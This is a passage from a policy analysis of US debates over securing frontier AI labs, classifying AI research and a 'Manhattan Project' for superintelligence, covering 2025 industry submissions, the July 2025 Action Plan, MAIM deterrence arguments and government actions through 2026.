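Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, put more weight on freedom from regulation. OpenAI's submission proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis through a single office, perhaps a remade US AI Safety Institute. Companies would keep the office informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get "classified threat intelligence", for example about Chinese economic espionage, and the chance to test models on secure federal premises.

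Participating companies would also get protection from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and wanted relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. The federal alternative would be optional, so OpenAI was asking the government to remove one possible source of compulsory security rules without replacing it with a binding federal standard. A single national standard might well be better than dozens of state ones, but Lehane did not propose one that companies would have to follow.

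OpenAI did want some secret AI. Lehane asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for work with no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite images or handling classified nuclear tasks. The models would probably have to run on government premises. A lab doing this work needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval for a company to handle classified information. Lehane complained that getting one could take a year or longer.

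Ordinary classification rules could cover such a model, because OpenAI would build it for the government from government secrets. They wouldn't automatically cover the general-purpose model it started from, which OpenAI could keep selling to other customers. Lehane showed little enthusiasm for controls on that model's weights. He said the controls, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against the need to get American models adopted abroad ahead of Chinese ones.

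### Google and Meta

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains fewer requests about spies. The company wanted "expanded threat sharing with industry" and joint research on the security of chips and data centers. It asked NIST and the Commerce Department to create guidelines for security protocols and "voluntary technical evaluations" of major AI risks. It made no request about clearances, but it asked that national security agencies be able to make more use of commercial, unclassified computing.

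Google urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Arnold and Gladstone AI worried about some of the same dangers, but Google wanted to decide for itself what to withhold.

Meta had the most to lose from any secrecy rule, since it published the weights of its Llama models. Most of its submission argued for open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta warned that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta answered this kind of objection by arguing that Chinese developers would publish capable models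 anyway. That argument is weaker the further behind Chinese models are, because publishing a model that Chinese developers can't yet match gives them something new.

Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure and easier to adapt to national security work, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Anyone can download an open model, so an agency can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data to the developer.

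Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that many respondents, including private companies and academic research bodies, praised the benefits of a strong open-source ecosystem. The French company Mistral argued that public access to model weights improves research and security, according to PYMNTS.

Anthropic and Meta disagreed about whether the government should restrict the movement of weights at all. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members at the time were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI security and safety, which all six companies could support (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

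### Security in exchange for land and power

The think tanks wrote more about why the labs were insecure. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington innovation policy group, called the labs' poor security "a clear market failure". Like Aschenbrenner, it argued that if only one lab paid for strict security, that lab might fall behind its rivals. If a model is stolen, much of the harm falls on the public, while the developer can keep selling the model even if a foreign army has a copy.

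The institute proposed that the government help companies build AI data centers quickly in exchange for security commitments. The government would create "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could build data centers using at least 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as Anthropic expected training one frontier model to take by 2027. The zones might be on federal land, at retired coal plants or near existing nuclear plants. Officials would speed up environmental permits, help finance new kinds of power plants, and use the Defense Production Act to give builders priority for gas turbines and transformers.

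This plan is attractive because it could make up for the time a lab loses to its rivals by adopting strict security. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strict security would delay a lab's next model by three months. A lab that accepted the delay alone would fall three months behind its competitors. But if the zone also got its data center running a year earlier, the lab would come out nine months ahead, and its competitors would have a reason to accept the same conditions. Power and permits were among the labs' main concerns in 2025, so the government had something valuable to offer.

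The Institute for Progress proposed starting with existing government security standards, which it admitted were not enough against the most sophisticated attackers. It therefore also wanted officials to help with secure building design, staff screening, the supply chain and attempted break-ins. It asked for the Defense Department to build and run a pilot data center at SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels. No AI training data center had reached that level, but the institute thought one probably could within a few years. Existing classified data centers were a poor guide because their designers had not had to make thousands of AI chips work together at full speed.

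The pilot would also have tested new technology. Confidential computing already worked for a single rack of the newest Nvidia chips, but not reliably enough for a whole cluster. The chips were also vulnerable to physical tampering and to spies who could read their electromagnetic signals. Much of the protection that Anthropic wanted NIST to write standards for did not exist yet, so labs could not buy it.

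The institute supported open models, except those with abilities that strongly favor attackers in areas such as hacking and biotechnology. It said these models "will need to be kept secure from adversaries", but not who would decide which models fell into this group. It also wanted the government to admit more foreign AI researchers, since most AI researchers with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. A blanket clearance requirement would work against that aim, and the staff screening that the institute proposed for the zones might too.

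Two other groups proposed variations on this bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called the labs' defenses "woefully inadequate" and wanted the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency to help improve them. Intelligence agencies would offer regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, and officials would then help fix whatever the testers found. The tests would be "voluntary for labs", but a company that declined them could not get defense contracts or other sensitive government work, and a lab that leased a federal site would have to accept them.

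The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asks NIST for standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5. These would cover algorithms and training data as well as weights, so they would extend to secrets that a guarded data center can't protect. It also asks for classified threat briefings for developers, a trial program for sharing information about attacks, and official recognition of AI as critical infrastructure, with the Department of Homeland Security as its lead agency.

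### The case for help without classification

Most of the submissions that dealt with lab security fit a single argument, although the groups did not file a joint position and Google and Meta wanted less from the government than the think tanks did. The argument is that the labs are badly protected because any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, and because companies lack the abilities of an intelligence agency. A company can't read a foreign spy service's messages, for instance, so it may not know which of its suppliers that service has bribed. The government can learn such things and tell the company. It can also write standards that apply to everyone and lend skilled attackers to test the company's defenses. It can do all this without owning the models or deciding what researchers may publish.

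Leaving companies in charge has advantages. They can keep selling their models, which pays for the next ones, and outside security specialists can keep studying the models. Researchers can change jobs or work with foreign colleagues without asking an official. A company can ignore government advice that turns out to be wrong, whereas a mistaken classification rule would bind every lab until someone changed it. The government would also have less to undo if AI proves less dangerous than people fear.

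This arrangement, which leaves the companies in charge, appeals even to people who accept much of Aschenbrenner's account of the threat. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) cites Aschenbrenner's essay for the point that labs can't yet protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from China. Bullock calls fixing this "a crucial national security imperative" but still welcomes the plan.

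### Whether voluntary help could stop a determined state

The most serious objection to a voluntary program is that it relies on busy companies making an effort, while a state can put years of work and thousands of people into stealing a model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy accepted part of this. It thought state spies might soon be more than even the richest companies could "effectively counter alone", and that only governments had the necessary powers and intelligence. RAND had reached a similar view about SL5 in 2024. But this objection applies to companies working alone, and the labs and think tanks asked for government help so that companies wouldn't have to.

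Whether that help would be enough depends partly on whether companies acted on it. If the NSA found a serious flaw in a lab's network, the lab might delay the repair to avoid interrupting a training run. The market failure that the Institute for Progress describes makes such delays quite likely. Free intelligence and free tests make security cheaper, but strict rules still take up research time. By the institute's reasoning, OpenAI's optional partnership would therefore achieve less than a deal that gives the company power or permits only if it meets the standard.

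Conditions can also fail if a company builds outside a zone or decides that government contracts aren't worth the trouble. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected labs to welcome security help, which seems reasonable for a penetration test but less so for rules that would slow every researcher. A zone would do most to protect model weights, which have to be in a data center when the model is running. It would do much less to protect the company's offices, where researchers discuss ideas that may be just as valuable.

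Insiders are the hardest threat to stop. Guards and encrypted chips can't keep a researcher from leaving with a new training method they already know, and the clearances Anthropic asked for wouldn't necessarily cover that researcher. Prosecutors can charge insiders who steal secrets, as they did with the Google engineer, but usually only after the theft. A government that required clearances for everyone on a project could reject some risky people beforehand, though spies have obtained clearances too.

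The objection is therefore strong against a voluntary program, especially when the secret is an idea. It is a weaker argument for classification, because the compulsory standards that Mitch and colleagues describe would also force a lab to repair its network. Advocates of classification need another reason, such as the danger that a lab will choose to publish something it should keep secret.

### What the administration adopted

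The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, so it imposed few duties directly on companies. The administration adopted the general idea of helping labs with security, but not the bargains that would have given companies a strong reason to accept strict rules.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | What the July plan recommended |
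|---|---|---|
| Share threat intelligence with labs | Anthropic, Lehane for OpenAI, Google, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A new center to share AI threat information across critical infrastructure; no mention of classified briefings for labs |
| Speed up clearances for lab staff or premises | Anthropic, Lehane for OpenAI | No recommendation |
| Write security standards for AI data centers | Anthropic, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Standards for high-security data centers, mainly for military and intelligence use |
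| Help labs resist spies, including with attempted break-ins | Institute for Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders; no program of break-in tests |
| Tie federal help for data centers to security | Institute for Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal land and faster permits, with limits on equipment from foreign adversaries but no duty to protect weights |
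| Build a secure pilot data center | Institute for Progress | More classified computing for agencies; no pilot from which labs could learn |
| Evaluate models for national security risks | Anthropic, Lehane for OpenAI, Google, Institute for Progress | Evaluations in partnership with developers |
| Make foreign AI projects an intelligence priority | Anthropic | Agencies to prioritize, collect and share such intelligence |
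| Restrict exports of certain weights | Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; nothing on weights |
| Leave open models unrestricted | Meta | A "supportive environment" for open models |

The administration gave the labs nearly everything they wanted on evaluations. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would lead tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also examine foreign models. Anthropic had argued for this because its tests showed that DeepSeek's R1 would answer most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking clearly meant harm. The US government could not have kept R1 from the public by classifying it, since a Chinese company had already released it worldwide, but officials could still learn about its risks by testing it.

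The administration was less clear about what would happen after a bad evaluation. It told the center to work with developers but did not recommend giving officials the power to stop a release. An evaluation could thus show the government that a model was dangerous without the model being kept secret.

The Action Plan's strictest security language applied to the government's own data centers. Those that ran AI on sensitive military and intelligence data would have to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to SL5, but the plan justified it by the sensitivity of the government's data. Commercial labs didn't have to meet any such standard, even for models they also supplied to the military, so spies could try to steal the weights from the company instead of the government.

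The administration also adopted half of the bargain the Institute for Progress had proposed. It offered companies federal land and faster permits without requiring them to show that they could protect their model weights. It did want technology from China and other adversaries kept out of the infrastructure, which would help against some kinds of sabotage. Once a company has its permits, the government has less to offer in return for better security.

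The administration largely took Meta's side on open weights. It wrote that whether to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer". It argued that startups could use open models without depending on a single supplier, that academics needed access to weights for rigorous experiments, and that businesses and agencies could use open models with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become the standard in business and research around the world. The plan did not include the exception that the Institute for Progress wanted for especially dangerous models.

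This position leaves publication to the developer, so it is hard to combine with classifying weights. The administration could still have decided to restrict a particularly dangerous model later, since the policy document didn't bind it permanently. But in July 2025 it saw more strategic value in getting the world to use American models than in keeping them all secret.

In *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and security coordination, and noted that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It still wanted strict export controls and standards that would make AI development more transparent. Arnold, who later proposed classification, thought the plan left the labs exposed to Chinese spies. The administration had told agencies to help the labs without saying how secure the labs had to become. Bullock said the plan's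 value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

### From general help to shared guidelines

By 2026, researchers could describe more specifically what this help should include. The lower levels in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets require little beyond good industry practice, so voluntary guidelines at those levels should be fairly easy to agree on. They would mostly help the labs that had fallen behind the others.

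A lab that adopted the higher levels alone might lose time and some of its best people to a rival with looser rules. Advice from RAND or NIST can't remove that disadvantage, which the Institute for Progress also identified in 2025. The institute later called for shared security guidelines, tested in a government facility. The tests could show labs how much a given rule slows research before anyone had to adopt it. Most labs might voluntarily accept a rule that slowed research only slightly. But if the slowdown was large, each lab would want to know that its competitors were bound by the same rule, and guidelines alone couldn't ensure that.

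## The case against state secrecy and a Manhattan Project

The AI companies that responded to the White House in 2025 mostly wanted government support without government control. Other critics object to the goal itself. Some think a national race for superintelligence would push the United States and China toward war. Others think officials have drawn the wrong lessons from the atomic bomb, or that no government should control a technology with so many peaceful uses. The critics disagree with one another, particularly about how closely AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

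### Why rivals might attack the project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would not let the United States finish a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. They were responding to the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation, and they picture the project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, visible to satellites.

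Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would threaten China whether or not the United States could control the result. If the United States lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if it kept control, China would be at its mercy. The Chinese government would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and the American government would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack, but under MAIM a country would strike while its rival was still doing research.

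A country could start with espionage, such as breaking into a lab's Slack messages or its employees' iPhones. It could then covertly sabotage the lab by having hackers make chips fail more often or bribing an insider to tamper with the training data. Training runs go wrong for so many ordinary reasons that the lab might not suspect an attack. If that failed, the country could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

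They also doubt that the project could be secured. An underground data center might survive missiles, but it could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be very hard to cool or expand. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want each power to make clear how it would respond to a threatening project. They want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections to show which sites are safe to leave alone. AI systems might one day do the inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model. Extreme secrecy would undermine these measures. A country that couldn't see inside a rival's data center might attack one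 that only ran chatbots, or mistake a stalled project for a serious threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues still want much better security at the labs. They want companies to limit access to model weights, watch for insider threats and close the blinds during internal presentations. The government would require break-in tests, share intelligence about foreign hackers, and change the law so that companies could vet applicants more thoroughly. These measures are meant to stop both well-funded terrorists and employees who might publish a model because they believe everyone should have it.

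Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose security meant to stop the most capable states, which is the purpose of RAND's SL5. They call security at that level "implausible" and think that pursuing it would take years and damage American research. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. They also think SL5 measures would make sabotage more likely. They think a public release of weights that could help terrorists build a biological weapon may be a far greater threat than theft by China.

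This position is consistent, but it would be hard for an American president to accept. If China can steal much of what American labs discover, it has less reason to fear being left behind and less reason to attack. The United States would have to tolerate some theft for the sake of stability.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if spies can get into an American project, China can keep pace and the United States gains little, but if spies can't get in, China may attack. Katzke and Futerman accept race supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that this makes racing a bad idea. Corin Katzke also contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy*, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

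Some opponents of a Manhattan Project see three ways the United States could avoid the risk of war, but find problems with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but construction, electricity use, chip purchases and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race itself and see no need to attack, but that would require a very close race, in which neither country could slow down for safety without falling behind. Strict security could also make an attack easier, since concentrating the work in one place gives an enemy a single target.

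### How much a race is worth

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China could agree not to race, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that is sure what its rival will do should therefore do the same.

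Neither country can be sure what the other will do. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, even a fairly suspicious government should hold back, and inspections wouldn't have to be perfect.

The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If that score were 9.5, a country would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman score it low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would choose a much higher number because he thought the winner could disarm its enemies and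 use its lead to make the technology safe. The model doesn't show who is right about what would follow a victory.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would knowingly accept a risk to all of humanity. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build it.

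Supporters of a government project reply that private development provokes rivals too. The Harris brothers of Gladstone AI expected China to steal from a private lab that came close to superintelligence and then sabotage it. On this view, leaving the work to companies only makes the target less well defended. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly supports them, since it describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" already underway at large corporations. Chinese military leaders who feared superintelligence would be unlikely to feel safer because a private company was building it.

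This reply is a good argument against doing nothing, but a government project could still be more provocative than private development. Companies build models for customers, and a rival has some reason to believe that this is their main purpose. A secret project with the announced goal of military dominance would leave much less doubt that its purpose was military. In one outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an American project overtakes China and stays under control but never produces a superintelligence or a new superweapon, and China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

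MAIM has its own weakness, the lack of a clear trigger for an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run would lead to superintelligence, or whether a rival would recognize it in time. A country might wait until it was too late, or attack early and start a war over an ordinary model. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on thresholds, which would be hard for an ability no model has yet shown.

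### What the comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out

*Superintelligence Strategy* draws on nuclear history to argue against a Manhattan Project, but other critics think the comparison itself causes problems. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, she writes, but the comparison with nuclear weapons now dominates. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Advocates of international limits on AI also use the comparison when they look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency for ideas.

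Gibbons thinks the comparison deserves more scrutiny on who has the authority to use the technology, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and what it means to call AI development a Manhattan Project. She wants the US government to have more time and room to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

She finds the comparison partly useful on the question of authority. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, from anywhere in the world. The heads of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, likewise decide as individuals to release models that could eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. Many people dislike such concentrated power in both cases. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to order the first use of nuclear weapons, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the current policy, and some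 other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision.

But the two decisions lead to harm in very different ways. A president who launches a missile knows what it will do, and it could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. When a chief executive releases a model, other people may use it much later to attack a power grid, manipulate a market or develop a biological weapon. Gibbons cites two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that people can use and improve.

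The Manhattan Project guarded a weapon that the government never intended to share with the public, whereas AI companies build models for millions of people to use. Much of the danger from these models depends on who gets access and what the developer lets them do. Classifying training methods would not stop a customer from misusing a model already on sale. But this difference can also support keeping the most dangerous weights secret, because a developer can't recall them once they are public.

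A state project also might not prevent one person from deciding alone, since it could just move the decision from a chief executive to a president. The Harris brothers wanted several leaders to approve major decisions, which would help, but a company could adopt the same rule.

The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison because AI developers understand their systems less well than the physicists understood the bomb. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the scientists went ahead because their calculations put the risk below that. They could calculate this risk because nuclear physics rested on solid theory. AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so they have no comparable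 way to calculate the risk of losing control. This makes outside checks more valuable for AI than they were for the bomb, but strict secrecy would leave fewer people able to carry them out.

An opinion article in Common Dreams says that some atomic scientists worried about the military use of their work, but wartime secrecy suppressed their objections. The Manhattan Project went on in the name of beating Germany even though the German threat had largely receded. Researchers on a secret AI project could face the same difficulty if they discovered that China was further behind than they had thought, or that their own models were harder to control, because they could tell their superiors but not the public.

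People can support strict controls on AI without thinking it resembles nuclear weapons in every way. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that comparisons with electricity, software and the printing press are helpful, but think they understate the danger. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are useful but can also cause mass destruction. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium because developers need large quantities of them and governments can track them. The analogy fits chips fairly well but is much weaker for training methods. Someone can therefore accept that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still conclude that the government should control the hardware and leave most of the research unclassified.

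### Too many uses for one owner

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to government control of AI even without secrecy. His paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the state owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. When Thierer wrote in June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed financial stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

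Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. Firms try different designs and business models, most of which fail, and nobody can reliably pick the winners beforehand. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer expects that political judgment would replace experiment and harm innovation, free speech and the country's competitiveness. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes or rules that apply generally. He thinks calls for political control accompany every major technological revolution, especially in communications and computing.

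The transformer shows how his argument applies to secrecy. OpenAI and many other companies developed uses for the design before Google did. If the government had classified the transformer in 2017, Google might have been the only company allowed to work on it. Americans would probably have had fewer good AI products and received them later. But Chinese companies learned from the published paper too, so the example also supports the case for secrecy.

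Thierer's objection is strongest against a single government project, which would have no domestic competitor. It applies less to proposals like Arnold's, which would leave the labs private. Supporters of a government project could answer that companies would still do the technical work, as Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers expected. They could also cite the labs' weak security, which the Institute for Progress saw as a market failure. Neither answer explains how one project would replace the rivalry between labs.

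Some people who want a larger role for the state share part of Thierer's skepticism. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory tests of AI safeguards, but they are wary of licensing developers because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make companies partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm.

Katzke and Futerman worry more about democracy than innovation. They argue that a system powerful enough to defeat any foreign army would also give the people who controlled it an overwhelming advantage at home and make a coup much easier. A rushed and strictly secret project would give Congress and the public little chance to prevent one. Aschenbrenner cited a similar fear about chief executives to argue for government control, but Katzke and Futerman see the same danger whether a company, a project leader or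 part of the security establishment is in charge. They therefore want countries to agree not to race to build superintelligence.

### Khosla and Andreessen

Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued about these questions on X in early March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, Khosla, an early investor in the company, praised them both and called the lawsuits a distraction from building AGI. Andreessen, who runs a venture capital firm, accused Khosla of lobbying for a ban on open-source AI. According to Fortune China (2024), Andreessen saw open models as protection against a few large companies and government bodies controlling access to the most advanced research.

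Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). He thought AI mattered even more for national security than the Manhattan Project had, and described "a tech economic war with China" that America had to win (quoted in Benzinga's *'Would You Open Source The Manhattan Project'*).

Andreessen then took the comparison to what he saw as its absurd conclusion. If AI was like the atomic bomb, OpenAI ought to be as secure as a bomb project. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he instead considered the company a tempting target for Chinese spies, and described it in the words quoted in the title. He wrote that the government should therefore nationalize OpenAI. Andreessen was a committed defender of open AI research, so he meant this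 as a challenge to Khosla rather than a policy proposal.

Andreessen's challenge exposed a gap in Khosla's position. If AI is too important to national security to publish, it is hard to see why a poorly defended private company should be trusted to guard it. But the argument only works on people who find a government project absurd, and Aschenbrenner soon argued for one in earnest. Khosla could also have answered that OpenAI should improve its security and stay private, as Anthropic and several think tanks proposed a year later.

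Both men had money at stake. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed. Andreessen's startups could benefit from free models, and he sat on the board of Meta, which published them.

### Did Biden officials threaten to classify AI research?

Andreessen later said that officials had seriously raised the possibility of classifying AI research. He said he met members of the Biden administration in May 2024 and found the conversations "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He said the meetings were a major reason he endorsed Donald Trump.

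He told the story several times. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he said officials had warned him not to bother with AI startups because the government would control two or three large companies and nobody else could succeed (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*). In December 2024 he told Bari Weiss on her podcast *Honestly* that startups were "not going to be allowed to exist", as quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

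Andreessen also made the claim about secrecy in the Weiss interview. He said he had objected that the government couldn't restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Mind Matters quotes a January 2025 interview in which he told a slightly different version, with officials saying they would classify "math or A.I." if they needed to. In both versions, the officials claimed a power they might use later but didn't say they had decided to use it.

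On a podcast in July 2024, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz said the two of them had met White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The conversation, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doesn't connect any of the three to the remark about physics. It is unclear who made the remark, how seriously they meant it, or how the others in the room remember it.

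Horowitz also complained that the White House believed only a few companies would be able to build large models. Officials could have predicted this because the industry is expensive, without planning to outlaw everyone else. Andreessen may have mistaken a prediction for a threat, or officials may have been blunter in private than Horowitz's description suggests.

Sam Altman disputed part of Andreessen's story when Weiss asked him about it in an interview, which Fox Business covered in *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman rejected the idea that officials had planned to let only a few companies build AI, TechCrunch reported, but he did not address the remark about classification. He was critical of the administration's approach to AI, so he had no obvious wish to protect it. But OpenAI would probably have been one of the favored companies, which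 gave him a reason to deny that such a plan existed.

The administration's public position was much milder than the one Andreessen described. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, an agency in Raimondo's department advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. That advice makes it unlikely that the administration had a settled plan to make AI mathematics secret, although individual officials may have held other views. Such a plan would also have needed Congress, because the born secret rule covers nuclear weapons and materials, not AI or physics as a whole.

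David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026 and said the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America. Sacks was a political ally of Andreessen, so his endorsement does not independently confirm the account. Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups backing Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The publication, which hosted the Weiss interview, also disclosed that he and his wife were among its early investors.

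Techdirt accuses Andreessen and Horowitz of caring more about access to politicians than about open technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Techdirt found no sign that either investor had publicly regretted supporting Trump. Andreessen now serves on the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. His later conduct makes him a less convincing advocate of limits on state power than Thierer, who criticized the Trump administration's plans, but it isn't evidence of what officials said in 2024.

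## How Washington responded, 2024 to 2026

As far as the public record shows, the US government did not classify any private AI lab's research between October 2024 and early December 2026. It came closest at the end of that period, when the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on codebreaking. Officials did make much of their own testing of AI models secret, and in June 2026 they also began to control when companies could release models.

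| Step | Did it make AI research secret? | Did it make government tests secret? | Did it control release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | No | Some of them | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | No | Yes, the benchmarks and the threshold | Only if the developer agrees |
| Memorandum 11, June 5, 2026 | Not in its public text | Possibly some test methods | No |
| Commerce Department directive to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | No, but it barred foreign staff from two models | No, though officials gave few reasons | Yes |
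| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | No | No | Yes, with the company's consent |

### The 2024 memorandum and the bills of 2025

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Marc Andreessen has said that at meetings five months earlier, officials talked of classifying the mathematics behind AI, but the memorandum contained no plan to do so. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, AGORA's catalogue entry, lists it as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

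In his memorandum, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, to examine new models from developers who agreed. The NSA would develop classified tests of how much a model could help with hacking, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers. Some of these tests are kept secret for good reason, since a question that tests whether a model can design a warhead may itself contain Restricted Data. Biden also told agencies to give developers timely warnings about foreign spies, and he treated attracting foreign AI experts as a matter of national security. A general security clearance requirement at the labs would have made it harder to attract them.

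Congress considered going further in June 2025, when a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. Jason Ross Arnold endorsed it that August. The bill is best known for requiring the NSA to write a security playbook, but the NSA would also have to study a question taken from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, namely which levels of security, if any, could be reached only with substantial government involvement in building or overseeing the most advanced AI. It would then describe a hypothetical effort to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with rules for protecting weights, vetting staff and granting clearances. Under the bill, this part of the study authorizes no regulation. Passing it would therefore not make any lab's research secret, but it would give a later president a plan for doing so. The NSA could put its detailed methods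 and intelligence in a classified annex, while general advice for companies would stay public.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much tougher bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights if officials asked. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

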